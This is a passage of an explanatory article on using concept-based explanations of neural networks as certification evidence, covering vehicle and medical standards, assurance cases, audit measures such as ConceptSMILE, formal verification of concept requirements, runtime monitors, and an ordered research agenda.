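ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers dangers that arise even though nothing is broken, such as when a system misjudges a scene. According to Fresz and colleagues, it recommends analysing machine-learning software to show that its decisions depend on relevant data and not on artefacts. Manufacturers can make this analysis a pass-or-fail criterion in testing.

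This comes closer than the AI Act to treating an explanation as a test that a system can fail, but someone still has to set the threshold. For a planner, a manufacturer would have to decide in advance how much a "car ahead" concept may influence the score for obeying traffic lights, and show that the explanation method measures this influence correctly.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends vehicle safety work to AI in production cars. It requires a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the AI system is safe enough. An explanation could be part of that evidence, and how much the argument relies on it would depend on the other evidence.

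ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), which is not specific to any industry, describes what developers, users, regulators and others may want from explanations, and which approaches could meet those aims at each stage of a system's life. It can help a manufacturer and an assessor use the same terms, but it does not set a score that an explanation must reach. The related vocabulary standard defines explainability as the ability of an AI system to express the important factors behind its results in a way people can understand. Leue and colleagues want definitions to explicitly include the correctness of explanations. That would help certifiers, because a convincing but false explanation can make people think they understand a system.

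The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, treats explainability as part of transparency. In guiding principles published with its Canadian and British counterparts in 2024, it recommends giving users information about a device's purpose, performance and limits, and about its logic "when available". A device without an explanation of its logic can therefore still follow the principles.

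Explanations can also affect whether the FDA regulates a product as a device. US law exempts some software that advises health professionals, if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations and the software meets several other conditions. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify, so a melanoma classifier remains a device no matter how good its explanations are.

The exemption relies on professionals reviewing the basis for the AI's advice, but the CORA study found that physicians who can read an AI's sources may still follow wrong advice.

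### Should approval depend on explanations?

*Explainable AI* (2026) argues for certifying systems by performance and explainability together, which it calls "trust by understanding". Good test results alone leave it unclear where a system stops working, how it fails, what biases it has and who is liable. Explanations could reveal why a model might fail before it does, and leave a record for auditors. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that it considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical uses in aviation if nobody can understand or trace how they reach decisions.

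The limits of testing support this side. Suppose testers want 95% confidence that a system fails in less than a share $p$ of cases. If they observe no failures in $n$ independent tests, they need

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

Showing by testing that a system fails no more than once in 10,000 uses takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. For the most severe failures in large aircraft, the usual limit is about one per billion flight hours, which would require three billion hours without a failure. The tests also have to resemble real use, and nobody can be sure that they include every unusual situation.

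The sceptics reply that an explanation does not supply the missing probability. One interviewed expert considered explanations relevant only if someone can guarantee their correctness. Another hoped for formal verification and performance measures instead, and a third wanted models simple enough to understand directly, with no learning after release. Rudin's argument for built-in explanations supports the third position. Some interviewees thought AI should not be used in high-risk applications at all.

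These alternatives have gaps too. Formal verification gives the strongest result, but it often needs too much computation for large networks. It can also prove only properties that someone has stated precisely, so it can't verify a function such as pedestrian detection as a whole. Simple models avoid the problem only where they perform well enough.

One expert suggested a more fundamental change, approving AI if it is expected to reduce total injuries and deaths. Approval would then depend on average performance, and explanations would be largely optional. This could also allow a system that saves many people but repeatedly fails a particular group, a kind of fault that explanations can help find.

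The case for combining the methods is strongest when an explanation reveals a fault. If a concept-based method indicates that a classifier relies on rulers, and an experiment confirms it, an authority has good reason to withhold approval, whether or not the method is reliable in general. A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a classifier has a certain dangerous fault, and that the method never raises a false alarm. After a search that finds nothing, the remaining chance of a fault is

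$$\frac{0.2\,(1-d)}{0.2\,(1-d) + 0.8},$$

where $d$ is the probability that the method detects the fault if it exists. If $d$ is 0.9, the chance falls to about 2%. If $d$ is 0.1, it falls only to 18%. Those who call explanations "one small piece of evidence" and those who expect them to play a minor role could both be right, depending on $d$. For most of the methods and faults that matter to certifiers, nobody has yet measured it.

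## Turning an explanation into certification evidence

An explanation can serve as evidence only after someone has stated what it should prove. Suppose a manufacturer submits a concept-based explanation of its self-driving car to support the claim "the system brakes because it detects a pedestrian". Safety engineers would put this claim in an assurance case, a structured argument that divides a claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one. The standard ISO/IEC 15026 covers assurance cases. *Safety in AI systems*, from KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standards, describes them as suitable for complex AI systems.

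### One claim and its four supports

The claim about braking needs four supports:

| Support | What must be true | Available measurement | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The "pedestrian" score responds to pedestrians and little else | Precision, recall, overlap with marked regions | Agreed definitions, labelled rare cases |
| Dependence | That score leads to the braking | Deleting or changing the concept, completeness | Realistic edits, proof that the measures track faithfulness |
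| Stability | Small, irrelevant changes leave the explanation the same | Repeated runs, altered images | Error bars, agreed limits |
| Coverage | All this holds wherever the car may drive | Separate results for each condition, monitors | A way to tell whether the list of conditions is complete |

Delseny and colleagues list explainability as one of seven main challenges in certifying machine learning. The four supports also involve several of the other challenges, including specifying the function, obtaining representative data and ensuring robustness.

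Even with all four supports, the claim does not show that the car brakes for every pedestrian. Explanations of stops cover only the cases where the car braked, so the manufacturer has to measure its failures to brake separately. The explanation helps justify applying test results to new places. If the car brakes at pedestrian crossings because of the road markings rather than the pedestrians, it may pass every test at a crossing and still hit someone on an unmarked street.

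*Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation* (Schwalbe and Schels, 2020) shows where evidence from concept-based explanations would fit under ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars. Its argument that a network is unlikely to contain systematic faults rests on safe performance on representative tests, robustness to small changes, and correct concepts and relations inside the network. Engineers would list the concepts the task requires and write rules such as "a head usually belongs to a pedestrian" or "detection does not depend on the colour of clothing". They would then check the network against the rules and retrain it if necessary.

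Schwalbe and Schels explain where concept evidence fits in a safety argument, but their experiment covered only the search for concepts, so the paper does not include a complete example. They searched a traffic-sign classifier with 98.2% accuracy for directions that represent the digits on speed-limit signs. For the digit 3, their best method found an area whose overlap with the true area was 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. The search had to use a window large enough for a whole digit, because the lower halves of a 3 and a 5 look the same.

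A safety argument can also look complete when it is not. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (Cheng, Schuster and Burton, 2021) translates an argument about a safety measure for pedestrian detection into statements for a theorem prover. The translation exposes claims that the original argument needed but did not contain.

### Detecting pedestrians and little else

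The manufacturer first has to define "pedestrian". Labellers will disagree about a person pushing a bicycle or a child in a pushchair unless the definition settles such cases.

With labelled images, an assessor can calculate precision and recall, but the labels may be too crude for the results to be conclusive. In *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022) trained small linear models to find eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles in the activations of two object detectors. In the better detector, Mask R-CNN, the overlap between the areas found and the reference areas ranged from 0.18 for wrists to 0.44 for eyes. But the researchers had derived the reference areas from points marked on people's bodies, not from outlines of the body parts, so a low overlap could be partly due to the labels.

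### Whether the braking depends on the pedestrian

A tester can remove the pedestrian and see whether the car still brakes. This test can mislead when either of two reasons is enough on its own, as with the pneumonia model that needed only the X-ray or the note. Suppose the car brakes if it detects a pedestrian, or if it detects both a red light and a stopped vehicle. In a scene with all three, the car still brakes after the tester removes the pedestrian, even though detecting the pedestrian was enough to make it brake.

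*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* handles such cases by searching for sets of concepts. A set $X$ is sufficient for a decision $k$ if the decision survives every possible erasure of the other listed concepts:

$$h(\text{erase}(z, b)) = k \quad \text{for every } b \in \{0,1\}^n \text{ with } b_j = 1 \text{ for all } j \in X .$$

Here $z$ is the activation vector, $h$ is the rest of the network, and $b$ records whether the tester keeps (1) or erases (0) each of the $n$ concepts. The method looks for sufficient sets that contain no smaller sufficient set, which in the braking example are {pedestrian} and {red light, stopped vehicle}. It also looks for the smallest sets whose erasure changes the decision, which are {pedestrian, red light} and {pedestrian, stopped vehicle}. The manufacturer could then claim that the pedestrian was sufficient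 for the braking, but not that it was necessary.

The same procedure can test completeness, meaning how far the listed concepts account for the decision. If the car still brakes after the tester erases every listed concept, something outside the list must be enough to trigger braking.

In the experiments, "harbour" alone was sufficient for a classifier to label some images "ship", and "forest" alone was sufficient for "deer". These backgrounds are like the road markings at a crossing, so the method can give reason to suspect that a classifier relies on the background.

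However, its guarantee rests on several assumptions. One is that restoring a concept never reverses the original decision. This lets the researchers test whether a concept is sufficient with a single check. Without it, a model with 18 concepts would require checking $2^{17}$, or 131,072, combinations. The researchers report evidence for this assumption in their models, but it would fail in a car for which "barrier between road and pavement" counts against braking.

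The method also assumes that the tester can erase one concept without affecting the others. If the directions for "pedestrian" and "crossing" have a cosine similarity of 0.5, removing everything along the "pedestrian" direction also removes a quarter of a pure "crossing" signal. The car might then stop braking because it no longer detects the crossing. Editing the road scene instead avoids this problem but may introduce unintended changes.

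### ConceptSMILE: an audit with five measures

In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) tried to audit concept explanations more broadly. Using photographs of the retina, they audited two systems that report three concepts: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The systems were MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, and Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model that answers a fixed question about each concept.

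The audit has five steps:

1. The system scores each concept in the original photograph.
2. The researchers divide the photograph into about seven regions and black out different combinations of them, producing 50 altered versions.
3. The system scores the concepts again, and the researchers record how much each score changed.
4. They train a small surrogate model to predict the change from the list of blacked-out regions. A version at distance $d$ from the original has the weight $e^{-d^2/\sigma^2}$, so versions close to the original count most. At $d = \sigma$ the weight is 0.37, and at $d = 2\sigma$ it is 0.02.
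5. They calculate measures of accuracy, fidelity, faithfulness, stability and consistency.

Accuracy measures whether the important regions are the medically correct ones. Fidelity measures how well the surrogate predicts the system's scores. Faithfulness is the correlation between how much of a concept's evidence the researchers blacked out and how far its score moved. Stability is the overlap between the old and new explanations after the researchers add a date or a hospital logo to the photograph. Consistency is the variation between repeated runs on an unchanged photograph.

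The measures can disagree about the same explanation, as two cases from different image collections show:

| Measure | MedSAM, lesions (HRF images) | Qwen2.5-VL, vessels (IDRiD images) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of regions (0.5 = chance, 1 = perfect) | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| Fidelity of the surrogate ($R^2$) | 0.89 | 0.35 |
| Faithfulness (correlation) | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Stability with a date added | 0.60 | 0.97 |
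| Stability with a logo added | 0.49 | 0.99 |

For MedSAM's lesions, the surrogate explained 89% of the variance in the score changes, but regions without lesions tended to rank as more important than regions with them. An auditor could pass or fail this explanation depending on which measure they used. Mollapour and colleagues recommend considering all five measures for each concept, but they set no limits and no rule for combining them.

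Part of the problem is that the names "fidelity" and "consistency" can mislead. Fidelity measures how well the auditor's surrogate predicts the concept detector, and it can be high even when the detector responds to the wrong things. Consistency was excellent, with standard deviations below 0.02 in all cases, but an explanation can be perfectly repeatable and still be wrong.

"Faithfulness" also has a narrower meaning in this study than in a safety argument. It means that the lesion score responds to the lesion, which belongs under detection. The audited systems did not make a diagnosis, so the study could not test whether a decision depended on the concepts. Applied to the car, the same audit could show that the "pedestrian" score falls when someone covers the pedestrian, but not that the score makes the car brake. Mollapour and colleagues state that their measures do not prove causation.

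Even this narrower relationship was often uncertain. With one of the two distance measures, the correlation was statistically significant for 7 of the 24 combinations of system, concept and image collection. The audit used only ten photographs from each collection, so the other 17 results do not show that the explanations were unfaithful. The black patches may also have distorted the results, as other substitutes for missing inputs do.

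To test whether such measures track faithfulness, researchers need networks whose basis for decisions they already know, like those Kim and colleagues trained on captioned photographs. A valid measure should give high scores to true explanations of these networks and low scores to false ones. *Explainable AI* also calls for validated measures of faithfulness and stability.

### Adding up the errors

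Suppose the explanation names the pedestrian correctly in 95% of cases, and the decision follows the named concept in 90%. If the two are independent, both are true in

$$0.95 \times 0.90 = 0.855,$$

or 85.5% of cases. Without independence, the figure could be anywhere from 85% to 90%. If the explanation is also stable in 95% of cases, independently of the rest, the total falls to 81.2%.

Coverage determines whether these rates apply on the road. If a tenth of the test cases are at night, an average of 85.5% could mean 90% by day and 45% at night.

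The rates also need confidence intervals. If an explanation is right in 38 of 40 test cases, the observed rate is 95%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 84% to 99%. By the rule of $3/p$, showing an error rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent cases without an error. A single error would raise the requirement to about 47,000 cases.

The 30,000 cases must be independent. A camera that takes ten pictures a second records that many in 50 minutes, but they may show the same few streets in the same weather. Each case also needs a correct label and a test of dependence. At two minutes per case, labelling and testing all 30,000 would take 1,000 hours.

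An authority would need stricter evidence for an explanation that the manufacturer cites as a reason to skip tests than for one that only guides debugging. If an explanation is used to skip tests, the limit on its error has to be based on the harm that a wrong explanation could cause.

### Proving requirements written in concepts

Testing covers individual cases, whereas formal verification can cover every point in a defined region. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, developed a language for requirements such as

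$$\text{predict}(\text{truck}) \Rightarrow \text{wheels} > \text{ears}.$$

One requirement is that whenever the network answers "truck", its activations match "wheels" more closely than "ears". CLIP turns captions about each concept into vectors, and a learned linear map converts the network's activations into CLIP's space so that they can be compared. A solver then searches a region of activations for any point that the network would classify as a truck but that matches "ears" more closely. If no such point exists, the requirement holds throughout the region.

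The choice of region can determine whether the proof succeeds. For example, suppose "wheels" minus "ears" equals $w_1 - 0.5\,w_2$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are two activations. If $w_1$ lies between 0.6 and 1 and $w_2$ between 0 and 1, the smallest possible difference is 0.1, so "wheels" is always greater than "ears". If $w_1$ can go down to 0.4, the smallest difference is −0.1 and the proof fails. But the point that gives this difference, (0.4, 1), may not correspond to any real photograph.

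Mangal and colleagues checked requirements on a classifier for ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Each check took only seconds, but the requirements held only in small regions. For trucks and cars, each region without violations contained a single valid input. Nobody knows how to mathematically define the region that contains all realistic images and nothing else.

The proof also depends on the concept map. In one example, the classifier misclassified a plane as a ship. CLIP recognised the plane in the photograph but not in the activations translated by the map. Mangal and colleagues therefore describe their proofs as sound only relative to the map.

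For the car, the direction of the requirement also matters. The statement "if the car brakes, the pedestrian concept is strong" supports an explanation. Its converse, "if the pedestrian concept is strong, the car brakes", is closer to a safety requirement, and the same language can express it. But a car can satisfy the converse while failing to detect a pedestrian, because the concept is then weak and the requirement does not apply.

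Later work changes some of these assumptions without removing the need for them. *Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth and Schwalbe, 2025) notes that CLIP may not distinguish similar shapes such as a circle and an octagon. It proposes learning concepts from labelled images, then searching near an image for violations of rules such as "red and octagonal means stop sign". It is a position paper without experiments, and a search that finds no violations is weaker evidence than a solver's proof that none exist. *FAME* (2026) avoids concept maps by working with input features such as pixels. It finds features that, when held fixed, guarantee the model's answer as long as the other features stay within a stated range. This guarantee is firmer, but it doesn't show whether those pixels represent a pedestrian.

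### Checking concepts while the car drives

A concept monitor checks rules during operation, so nobody has to prove them for every image beforehand. Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid tested the rule that body parts belong to a person. For each pixel, their monitor compares a body-part score $a$ with the detector's person score $b$. One version calculates the truth of the rule as

$$1 - a + ab .$$

If the arm score is 0.9 and the person score is 0.2, the rule's truth value is only 0.28, and the monitor can raise an alarm because the detector may have missed someone. If the person score is 0.95 instead, the truth value is 0.96.

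For the detector EfficientDet, one alarm setting caught at least 98% of the images with such errors, with a precision of at least 60%. Another reached 95% precision but was guaranteed to catch only 10% of them. The monitor was modestly able to rank images with errors above images without them, scoring 0.70 for EfficientDet and 0.63 for Mask R-CNN, where 0.5 is chance. It was more useful for finding patterns of failure, such as EfficientDet missing people whose faces were only slightly covered.

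The monitor identifies body parts from the activations of the detector it checks. If the detector misses both the person and the limbs, the rule appears to hold and the monitor raises no alarm. Schwalbe and colleagues also warn that assumptions about anatomy could make safety guarantees unfair, for instance if a rule fits some people's bodies better than others'.

*Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025) extends the CLIP approach to monitoring. The monitor compares all pairs of 18 concepts in a new image and checks whether the pattern looks more like earlier correct answers or earlier mistakes. This check was about 80% accurate. If it is equally accurate for correct and wrong answers, and the classifier is wrong in 3% of cases, then out of 10,000 images the monitor would flag 240 of the 300 mistakes and 1,940 correct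 answers. Only 11% of its alarms would be justified. A car that braked at every alarm would be unusable, but a developer could still use the alarms to select images for review.

Monitors can also help with coverage. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a readable monitor that feeds into a numerical safety argument. It excludes two of ten groups of conditions from the car's permitted operation and leaves the final judgement to a safety expert. This is a sensible alternative to claiming that an explanation holds everywhere, provided the car can detect when it is in an excluded condition.

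However, an unfamiliar scene is not always dangerous. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin and Dutta (2025) therefore predict future movements and check directly whether these would break a safety rule, such as avoiding collisions. Such a monitor may protect people better than a concept-based one, but it provides no evidence that an explanation is correct.

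### When the explanation has two forms

Suppose a car displays "braking for pedestrian" and draws a box around part of the camera image. The manufacturer has to show that the text and the box are each correct, and that they agree because both reflect what caused the braking.

Agreement between the sentence and the box may add very little evidence. Suppose each correctly indicates whether a pedestrian is present in 90% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are right in 81% of cases and both are wrong in 1%, so when they agree, they are right 98.8% of the time. If both come from the same internal signal and always fail together, they always agree but are right only 90% of the time. An assessor who sees only that they agree can't tell whether their errors are independent.

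As with the dots on the mole, a tester can remove the pedestrian and see whether the sentence, the box and the braking all change. The tester should also move the pedestrian without changing the danger, and check that the box follows while the sentence and the braking stay the same. These tests need many scenes, because an explanation may pass with one pedestrian at a crossing and fail with a group in the rain.

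Formal methods can verify part of an explanation. *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026) presents a system that translates the findings in a medical report into logical statements, then uses a solver to check whether the report's conclusions follow from them under a set of clinical rules. A language model drafted the rules, and clinicians corrected them. The guarantee holds only if the rules and the translation are correct, and it does not cover whether the findings match the image. A report that lists a nonexistent fracture could therefore pass the check if its conclusions follow from that finding.

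### Who has to produce the explanation

Because people can manipulate explanations, an authority cannot rely on the manufacturer's explanations alone. The manufacturer may produce the first set, but an independent assessor must be able to reproduce it from the actual model and generate new explanations for cases the manufacturer did not choose.

This would fit car industry practice. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, explains that compliance with ISO 26262 requires evidence, not verbal statements, and that the safety level determines how independent the assessment must be. For concept explanations, the assessor would need the model, the example images, the software and its settings.

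Limited access to a system can hinder an audit. Mollapour and colleagues wanted to include Google's Gemini in theirs, but the many altered images apparently triggered the provider's usage restrictions. Repeating an audit can also catch honest mistakes. Several accuracy entries in the *ConceptSMILE* results are identical to fidelity entries, which looks like a copying error.

### What research has to come first

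The missing research has an order, because some results are useless without others:

1. **Definitions and reference data.** Experts have to define the concepts that matter for a hazard and label enough examples, including rare ones. Without them, nobody can measure whether a system detects the concept.
2. **Networks with known reasons.** Researchers can build these in parallel with the reference data, for instance by training some networks to rely on pedestrians and others on road markings. If an explanation method found the planted fault in 29 out of 29 such networks, this would show with 95% confidence that it detects more than 90% of faults of that kind, since $0.9^{29} \approx 0.047$. This is affordable, but the planted faults have to resemble those that arise by accident.
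3. **Validated measures.** With these networks, researchers can find out which measures of dependence and completeness distinguish true explanations from false ones. They also have to test whether leakage can produce a good score.
4. **Error bars.** Once a measure is valid, researchers can determine how much its result varies with the example images, the layer, the random starting values and the way a tester removes a concept.
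5. **Thresholds.** Authorities and manufacturers can then derive limits from the hazard analysis. A limit on an unvalidated measure would encourage companies to improve the number without improving the explanation.
6. **Coverage of operating conditions.** Manufacturers would apply the validated measures in each condition and exclude or monitor those in which the explanation fails. Formal proofs could extend the results beyond the tested cases, but only if the concept map has passed the earlier steps.
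7. **Independent reproduction.** Standards bodies can then write a procedure that a second laboratory can follow, and test whether different laboratories reach the same verdict on the same model.
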